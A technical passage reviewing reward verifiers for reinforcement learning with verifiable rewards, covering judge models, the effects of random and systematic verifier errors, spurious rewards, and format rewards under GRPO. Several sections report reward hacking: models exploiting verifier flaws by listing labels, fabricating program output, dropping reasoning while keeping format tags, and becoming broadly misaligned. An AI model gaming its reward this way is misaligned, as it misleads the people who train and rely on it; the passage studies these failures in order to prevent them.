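| Judge and trained model | Extra training time | Rules alone | Rules and judge |
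|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, training Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7% | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| TinyV, training Qwen2.5-7B | about 6% | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| TinyV, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 6% | 57.2 | 60.0 |

TinyV takes less time than the R1-Distill judge because it gives only a verdict, while the R1-Distill judge writes out its reasoning first. The gains look similar, but TinyV's come largely from a benchmark its developers built from hard-to-check answers. Without that benchmark, TinyV's average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The developers also chose training problems on which the rule checker had made errors, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite another judge, xVerify, that was far more accurate than math-verify on stored answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

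The combination can also do harm. A correct answer now goes unrewarded only if both verifiers reject it, but a wrong one gets a second chance to pass:

$$e_-=e_-^{\text{rules}}\,e_-^{\text{judge}},\qquad e_+=e_+^{\text{rules}}+(1-e_+^{\text{rules}})\,e_+^{\text{judge}},$$

where the judge's rates refer to the answers that the rules reject. Suppose the rules reject 14% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, and the judge recovers half of the wrongly rejected answers but accepts 5% of the wrong ones. These rates for the judge are roughly what the averages of Huang and colleagues imply for R1-Distill.

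| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rewards for wrong answers, 50% of rollouts correct | The same, 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 14% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Rules and judge | 7% | 6% | 6% | 55% |

This may be a good trade-off on medium problems, but on hard ones more than half of the rewards would go to wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report a precision above 98% for their combination, but they measured it on stored answers, which were probably correct more often.

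It makes sense to repair the rules first and add a judge only for the kinds of correct answers the rules still often reject. A judge that gives only a verdict is the better choice. When Huang and colleagues trained with the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout. For problems the model rarely solves, the team should either use a judge with a very low false-positive rate or keep only those whose answers the rules can check.

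## What do wrong rewards do to training?

The harm from a verifier's errors depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how often they happen. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong reference answers lower the final score. The most harmful errors are those the model can learn to trigger. Training makes them more frequent, and the model may stop improving or lose abilities.

### Random errors

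Let $a$ be the verifier's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate (the earlier $e_+$ and $e_-$). Suppose the errors are random, so that a rollout's chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether it is correct. A correct rollout then earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, the mean reward is

$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a=a+Jp,\qquad J=1-a-b.$$

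After GRPO subtracts this mean, the average reward is $(1-b)-q=J(1-p)$ for a correct rollout and $a-q=-Jp$ for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$. If $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ and half of the rollouts are correct, then $J$ is 0.7, the mean reward is 0.45, and the average centred rewards are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5.

The sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning:

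- If $J$ is positive, the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the model learns, but more slowly.
- If $J$ is zero, as when a coin toss decides the reward, the updates have no consistent direction.
- If $J$ is negative, the verifier prefers wrong answers and training makes the model worse.

Few verifiers are worse than chance overall, but $J$ can easily be negative on a single problem. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct rollout, so $b=1$. It also accepts the wrong rollouts that match the reference, so $J=-a$.

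GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in a large group. For $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ this gives:

| True pass rate | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with errors | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
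| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

The same error rates therefore weaken the signal most on very hard and very easy problems. Rewards on these problems hardly vary, so GRPO normally enlarges the advantage of a rare outcome. Wrong verdicts make the rewards vary more, which reduces this effect.

Rad and colleagues then treat training on one problem as a competition between correct and wrong approaches. In their simplest model, the pass rate changes at the speed

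$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Whenever $J$ is positive, the pass rate eventually reaches 1, so noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends. The delay can be very long, however. Late in training, the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. Reducing the error to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many updates instead of 10 times as many. In a run of fixed length, random errors can therefore lower the final score even if this theory is right.

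Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The type of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J=0.3$ the model reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this, because false positives make the rewards vary more on problems the model rarely solves. At a pass rate of 20%, the advantage gap is 0.82 with mostly false negatives ($a=0.1$, $b=0.6$) and 0.63 with the two rates exchanged.

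### Errors the model can learn to trigger

This theory assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, which is reasonable only if nothing in a rollout predicts the error. If the verifier instead accepts every response with a certain feature, training rewards that feature and makes it more common, so $a$ rises towards 1. If the verifier makes no false negatives, $J$ falls to zero. Nearly every group then has zero reward variance, and learning stops.

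In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the true answer. They built one error at a time into the verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. With a correct verifier, both models went from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
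|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | Plateau |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Collapse |

With the verifier that accepted close answers, the false-positive rate was almost 1 by about step 50. The two word triggers had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With the polite word, the model mostly still worked through the sum correctly, but with the name of the programming language, it wrote a program and made up its output. Training reinforced this until accuracy was close to zero.

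Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. A common trigger with a negative $C(t)$ leads to collapse, because it usually comes with wrong answers. A common trigger with a positive $C(t)$ leads to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tend to die out before they do any harm.

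An error rate measured before training can't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept close answers on only one side of the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The final result was still worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

False negatives did less harm, even when they were extremely common. One verifier rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating words. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing in that subject.

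*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in a different task. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which reasons were relevant. One faulty verifier checked only whether the stated reasons were sufficient for the decision. The model learned to list more and more reasons, and its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

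Some of the faulty verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues used did no harm, because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones even though their scores were inaccurate. They therefore recommend measuring a verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two responses, before training. Selection error was 21% for the verifier that checked sufficiency and 3% to 5% for two harmless ones. Over-generous scores also did more damage than harsh ones.

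### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

According to the theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found large improvements anyway. Shao and colleagues report these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 |
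| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Since random rewards carry no information, the model must have improved for some other reason. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which leaves likely tokens more room to increase in probability and so can strengthen habits the model already has. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in program code, which often helps it find the right answer.

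In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on this effect and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping under random rewards mainly lowers the policy's entropy, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains for Llama and QwQ models, whereas Gupta and Joshi cite little improvement or losses for Llama and OLMo2. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues found that such rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of task. Llama almost never reasoned in code on either, so a habit of reasoning in code can't be the general explanation.

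Another possible explanation is that training helps the model recall test problems it has already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internal layers and attributed the gains to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards brought steady progress on newly generated arithmetic. Both results fit this explanation. Reported gains on other model families are harder to explain this way, so the cause is still uncertain. Even so, a gain on an old benchmark with a Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward is good.

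### Checking the incorrect labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "incorrect" labels used by Shao and colleagues, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. They examined 20 at random and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the stored answer.

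They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with these lists using math-verify and a model judge. This removed 16.4% of them and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. In a final manual check of 100 cases, the judge had made no mistakes.

When Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on these wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME than with correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Learning the expected format, without any information about correctness, is therefore enough to produce any gain it made over the untrained model.

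The wrong labels were easy to match because they came from the model's own mistakes. The average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and the model became more confident in its errors. With one attempt per problem, it still scored higher than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower.

Using random whole numbers as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. With such labels, a rollout earns a reward only by matching the number by chance. GRPO gives a single success among 16 rollouts an advantage of 3.9, so a few chance matches may have had a large influence.

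This explains part of the original result. In the runs by Shao and colleagues, models trained on incorrect labels scored 5 points lower than models trained on correct ones. After the cleaning, the gap was 9 points. But mislabelled data can't explain the gain from random rewards, which use no labels.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors made by human annotators. BIRD is a set of questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. This is a large gain from checking 600 examples, although an error rate of 62% is extreme.

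### When noise does little harm

Other experiments make RLVR look much more robust. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives $J=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

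In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming tasks. In the main experiment, they randomly reversed the verdicts for entire groups and redrew the errors each time a problem came up. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of clean training for noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40% and above.

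These differences are uncertain because the validation set has only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold, although later papers cite them for a 15% noise tolerance.

The structure of the noise mattered as well. The table shows the best validation score, on a scale where 1 means that every program passes all its tests:

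| Reward during training | Best score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 |
| Correct tests | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% of single rollouts reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of single test results reversed | 0.854 |
| Verdicts from a 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 |
| Verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 |

Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-2f)$ times its error-free value, so it keeps its direction as long as $f$ is below one half. Errors in single rollouts can also create reward differences between equally good answers. If all 8 rollouts in a group are correct and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the group has a 57% chance of mixed rewards. GRPO then pushes the model away from the correct answers that were randomly marked wrong. These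 pushes cancel out on average, but they make the updates noisier.

In the run with the smaller judge, the model's score peaked early and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. The model seems to have learned to exploit an error in the judge's grading, although Plesner and colleagues did not identify the error and did only one training run with each judge.

### Reconciling the results

Studies disagree about noise mostly because they look at different types of error. Random errors push the model in a different direction each time and partly cancel out. A wrong label pushes the model towards the same wrong answer every time it trains on that problem, and if the label comes from the model's own mistakes, the model already produces that answer often. Zhu and Kang argue that randomly reversing rewards is a poor imitation of practice because a rule-based verifier always scores the same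 response the same way. The damage from wrong labels also grows steadily with their number. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the reported tolerance of wrong rewards may partly be specific to Qwen models.

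**Training settings**, especially the KL penalty, explain some of the rest. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If a problem has a starting pass rate of 10% and the penalty is strong ($\beta=0.2$), a perfect verifier leads to a pass rate of 94%, but one with $J=0.7$ leads to only 79%, however long training lasts. With the weak penalty used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero ($\beta=0.001$), the difference disappears. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in runs with a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Adding clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

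### Can the algorithm compensate?

If an engineer knows the error rates, a simple correction gives the right reward on average. It replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, an accepted rollout gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Making this adjustment before GRPO computes the advantages has no effect, because the advantages don't depend on the scale of the reward. Making it afterwards mostly enlarges the update, much as a higher learning rate would, and also enlarges the noise.

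Another method needs only the false-negative rate, which a team can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small judge model. Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither method suits wrong reference answers, because an average error rate doesn't identify the problems where $J$ is negative. Zhu and Kang gave the second method the true noise rates and also tested Dr. GRPO, DAPO and two other variants. With half the labels wrong, none of them clearly beat plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with clean labels. On the database questions, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on repaired examples. Repairing the data is therefore a better use of effort than changing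 the algorithm.

A more accurate verifier can also help, even if a team can use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect one in every tenth step was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required it in every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

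### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of solving the problem. The usual sign is that reward rises while true accuracy falls. Suppose the share of rollouts the verifier accepts grows from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong grows from 10% to 40%. True accuracy then falls from 54% to 48%, even though reward has risen. Moya and colleagues show that reward hacking can reinforce itself, because accepted errors contribute more to each update as they become more common.

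Helff and colleagues (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, observed reward hacking with a simple rule-based verifier. The models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the response gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The verifier's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. A stricter verifier, which tested whether a solution still worked on an equivalent version of the task, kept the two rewards close.

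Weak test suites for code had a much milder effect in a preregistered experiment by Zhang, who fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same MBPP tasks with the same settings, rewarding one group using the original tests and the other using the additional tests in the extended version. After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points ahead, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely according to the statistical analysis.

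Zhang's models don't seem to have learned to exploit the wrong rewards. They already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and those programs' share of the rewards did not grow. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and their tasks were short, so larger models in longer runs may behave differently.

The contrast may arise because listing labels works on every task of the same type, while each weak test suite accepts different mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the false-positive rate constant.

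Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different error. When all 64 problems accepted the same error, the share ended at 16% on average, though results varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared error clearly became dominant. In a control without shared parameters, the number of problems that accepted the error made no difference.

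The explanation is that all problems update the same weights. A problem that accepts a certain wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. In the simplest case, the combined push has the same sign as

$$u-\bar V,$$

where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the average pass rate according to the verifier. An error accepted on 60% of problems therefore grows while the pass rate is 40% and shrinks once it reaches 80%. Real models share their parameters less evenly, so the formula gives only a rough direction.

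The most urgent errors to fix are therefore those that the model repeats across many problems. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, true accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors.

Earlier training can also teach a model to hack. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models first imitated example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only the examples that were truly correct removed the problem. Repairing the verifier also helps. In another experiment, fine-tuning a judge to reject known tricks prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found inputs that still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

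Models that learn to hack their rewards may also start to misbehave in other ways. Li and colleagues and Zhang both cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to hack in production training environments became more broadly misaligned. According to Zhang, not every wrong reward has this effect, because it depends on the behaviour having the meaning of cheating, and the wrong programs in Zhang's own study looked like honest attempts. But Zhang did not test for broader misbehaviour, so the study can't show that ordinary verifier errors don't cause it. A low rate of visible hacking also doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to hack. In another experiment Zhang cites, the rate fell to 3% under the true reward, but the model kept the underlying capability.

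## Should the reward pay for format?

A format reward gives credit for the format of a response rather than for a correct answer. Developers use one because the verifier has to find an answer before it can check it, and because other software may need the response in a fixed format. Most models learn the format without this reward if they already produce it some of the time. Even a small format bonus can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

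### Four designs

The required format is usually something a short program can check, such as a final answer in a box, reasoning between a pair of thinking tags, or a tool call with the right fields in the right order. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $f$ be 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if not. The main designs, with typical sizes, are:

| Design | Reward | Correct, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted |
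|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bonus | $c+0.1f$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Condition for any reward | $c\cdot f$ | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | $c$ if $f=1$, otherwise −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| No format reward | $c$ | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a separate bonus for correct format. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also uses one, giving 1 point for format and 1 for correctness on problems with checkable answers. On open-ended tasks, a reward model gives between −5 and 5 points for quality, so the same format point counts for much less. In their experiments with noisy tests, Plesner and colleagues instead used a penalty, giving −0.25 to any response without a block of Python code.

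*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a run with no separate format reward. The verifier read the answer from between two tags, so a correct answer was rewarded only if the response included them. With a suitable prompt, the base model usually wrote the tags even before training, and the reward for correct answers soon taught it to do so reliably. The developers also found more complicated rewards unnecessary and warned that they could leave room for reward hacking.

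A team can also teach the format beforehand, by training the model to imitate a set of well-formatted examples.

### How a small bonus becomes a large one

Suppose all 8 rollouts on a problem are wrong, but 6 have the right format and get a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. The formatted answers get an advantage of 0.025 / 0.0433 = +0.58, and the other two get −0.075 / 0.0433 = −1.73. These are the same advantages as in a group with 6 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

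The format bonus stays small when the group also contains correct answers, because these make the standard deviation much larger. Format therefore matters most on problems where correctness gives no signal. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, two thirds of its groups of 8 have no correct answer, and in those groups format alone determines the update. A filter that removes zero-variance groups should compute the variance from correctness alone, or it will keep these groups.

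The same thing happens when every answer is correct. If 7 of 8 correct answers use the required format, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, although its reward is 1.0 and the other seven each get 1.1.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem for fractional rewards in general. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named a recommended item, one person's vote can have the same effect as all 40. One run with such a reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a length control, trained normally, so the amplification doesn't always cause trouble.

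### Other ways to normalise

Dr. GRPO does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a small format bonus has only a small effect. In the all-wrong group, the advantages become +0.025 and −0.075, a tenth of what they would be if the same responses differed in correctness instead. Hsu and colleagues trained their biology model without this division, using small format rewards as part of a total reward of 0 to 2 points.

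Another option is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from Nvidia, compute

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}},$$

where $r_i^{(k)}$ is rollout $i$'s reward of type $k$, $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. They then normalise the result over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

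Their argument starts with a group of two rollouts, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other earns one or both. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when the other rollout earns both.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that two rewards can cancel out when they move in opposite directions. For example, if four correct answers without the required format each receive a reward of 1, and four wrong answers with it each receive 0.9, the difference is only 0.1. GRPO enlarges this difference, giving the two groups advantages of +1 and −1.

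The table compares the methods on the all-wrong group and on a second group. The second group has two correct answers, both formatted, and six wrong answers, four of them formatted. The format bonus is 0.1, and the figures for separate normalisation leave out the last step, which is applied over the batch.

| Method | All wrong: formatted | All wrong: unformatted | Second group: correct | Second group: wrong, formatted | Second group: wrong, unformatted |
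|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total reward | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.72 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| No division | +0.025 | −0.075 | +0.775 | −0.225 | −0.325 |
| Separate, equal weights | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.31 | 0 | −2.31 |
| Separate, weight of 0.1 on format | +0.06 | −0.17 | +1.79 | −0.52 | −0.75 |

Normalising the format and correctness rewards separately, with equal weights, makes format as important as correctness in every group and no longer discourages a wrong answer in the right format. To make format count for a tenth, an engineer has to put that weight on the normalised advantage, because normalisation cancels out any weight on the reward itself.

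Experiments with separate normalisation have given conflicting results. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3:

| Method | Average accuracy | Responses in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

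Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well but never learned the full format. The format reward was probably too small compared with the correctness reward, so the amplification was useful in this case.

Verma tried normalising the rewards separately in four runs, and none beat a simpler baseline that combined the rewards into one number. In the first run, correctness was only one of five equally weighted rewards, which diluted its signal; in the tool-calling experiment it was one of two. Two of the other runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against the method.

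Verma recommends giving the extra rewards only to correct answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues also favour such a condition when one goal is much easier than another, because training may improve the model mainly on the easier goal even if its weight is low. Restricting the bonus to correct answers removes the amplification in groups where every answer is wrong, but not in groups where every answer is correct.

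### Does the scale of the reward matter?

With only two possible rewards, it doesn't, because GRPO cancels any shift $b$ and any positive factor $a$:

$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 is the case $a=2$, $b=-1$. This doubles the advantages if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Adding a third reward level makes the spacing between levels important. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and any response without the required format −1. In a group with one correct answer, four wrong but formatted ones and three unformatted ones, the advantages are +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13. Training makes the four wrong answers more likely because their reward is above the group's average. With a plain 0/1 reward, their advantage would be −0.38.

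### Strict rules and weak base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty on base models. They compared a reward that depended only on correctness with one that gave −1 to any response that broke the format, such as one without a boxed answer. With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start but later lost accuracy, and its reasoning became shorter. With the correctness reward alone, Llama's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%.

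It is fairly clear that the penalty also discouraged many of Llama's correct solutions, because Llama often broke the format at first. Qwen's later decline is harder to explain. The comparison also tests only a very strict rule, under which a correct answer without a box scores lower than a wrong one with a box, so it provides little evidence about a small format bonus.

Teaching the format beforehand can also reduce final accuracy. Zeng and colleagues first trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate solutions from a set of about 15,000 short examples. This gave the model a head start in reinforcement learning but lowered the accuracy it eventually reached, and 500 steps of imitation lowered it more than 100 steps did. The short solutions probably taught a style of reasoning along with the format.

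### Prompt templates

A prompt can also bring out the format, but the wrong one can hide what a model is able to do. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, tested Qwen2.5-Math models before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template describes a conversation and asks for reasoning and an answer in separate tags. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

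| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

They then trained the smaller model with each of the three prompts that had no worked examples. With a suitable set of problems, all three runs ended at about 40%, so the gain from training was about 32 points with the R1 template but only 7 with the question alone. With the R1 template, the model needed a broader set of training problems to reach that score.

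Other models need a template. Without one, Llama and DeepSeek base models tended to continue the text instead of answering the question, and they answered more often with the R1 template. To choose a template, Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled responses to 500 problems and had another model count how many were attempts at an answer. This takes much less compute than a training run.

The prompt can matter even for a model that already follows instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) replaced a long system prompt with a short user message, and the untrained model's accuracy rose 6.6-fold. Choosing the best of 12 prompt variants raised it by roughly another 70%.

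### Three rewards for a small search agent

Jayadas and colleagues then trained this model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards, with three seeds each:

- **Exact match:** 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, otherwise 0.
- **Word overlap:** the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.
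- **Word overlap with a format floor:** the same score, except that a well-formatted answer with no overlap gets 0.1.

The table shows the exact-match rate on seven test sets for the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The last column shows the share of rollouts on multi-step questions that ended without an answer.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
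| Untrained model | – | – | – | 9.2% | – |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| Word overlap | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% | 12.7% |
| Word overlap with format floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% | 5.0% |

The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when measured by exact matches, probably because exact matches were rare and groups had only 5 rollouts, so many groups gave no signal. Larger groups might have solved this problem. Training with the exact-match reward may also just be slower, since its run with seed 44 reached 31.8% by step 310, above the 30.9% of the run with the format floor.

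The format floor made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was 0.9 points higher with the floor on two seeds and 1.0 point lower on the third. Runs with the floor had fewer unfinished rollouts, but when the model searched twice and then answered, it was right 34.1% of the time with the floor and 37.8% without it. That comparison is imperfect because the model with the floor also finished on questions that the other model left unfinished.

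A format reward also makes training curves misleading. At the first measurement, all three versions had exact-match rates between 4.5% and 4.8%, but the average reward was 0.045 with the exact-match reward and 0.113 with the format floor.

### Reward for empty tags

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it included the thinking tags, and another half depending on whether it included the word "Answer:". Partway through training, it stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward.

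The team then added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, and the model began to repeat three or four sentences before its prediction. Training it first on a set of examples with reasoning prevented the repetition. The set included only 170 pairs of ideas, far fewer than the 15,000 solutions Zeng and colleagues used, which may be why it did no obvious harm.

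The format reward probably didn't cause the loss of reasoning. Once every rollout has the tags, they all get the same format reward, which drops out of the advantages. Training then depends only on correctness, and this task didn't seem to need written reasoning. The model trained without examples scored 72.7%, slightly higher than the one that kept its reasoning, which scored 71.4%. A check for tags can't make a model reason, so a team that needs readable reasoning has to examine the text between the tags.

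### Telling format from ability

If the verifier can read a share $F$ of the responses, and a share $a$ of those are correct, the measured accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=F\cdot a.$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% during training. If the share of readable responses, $F$, rose from 50% to 95%, then accuracy among those responses, $a$, only rose from 60% to 63%, and nearly all of the gain came from format. Logging both numbers takes no extra sampling. The split is not exact, because the responses that become readable may belong to harder problems.

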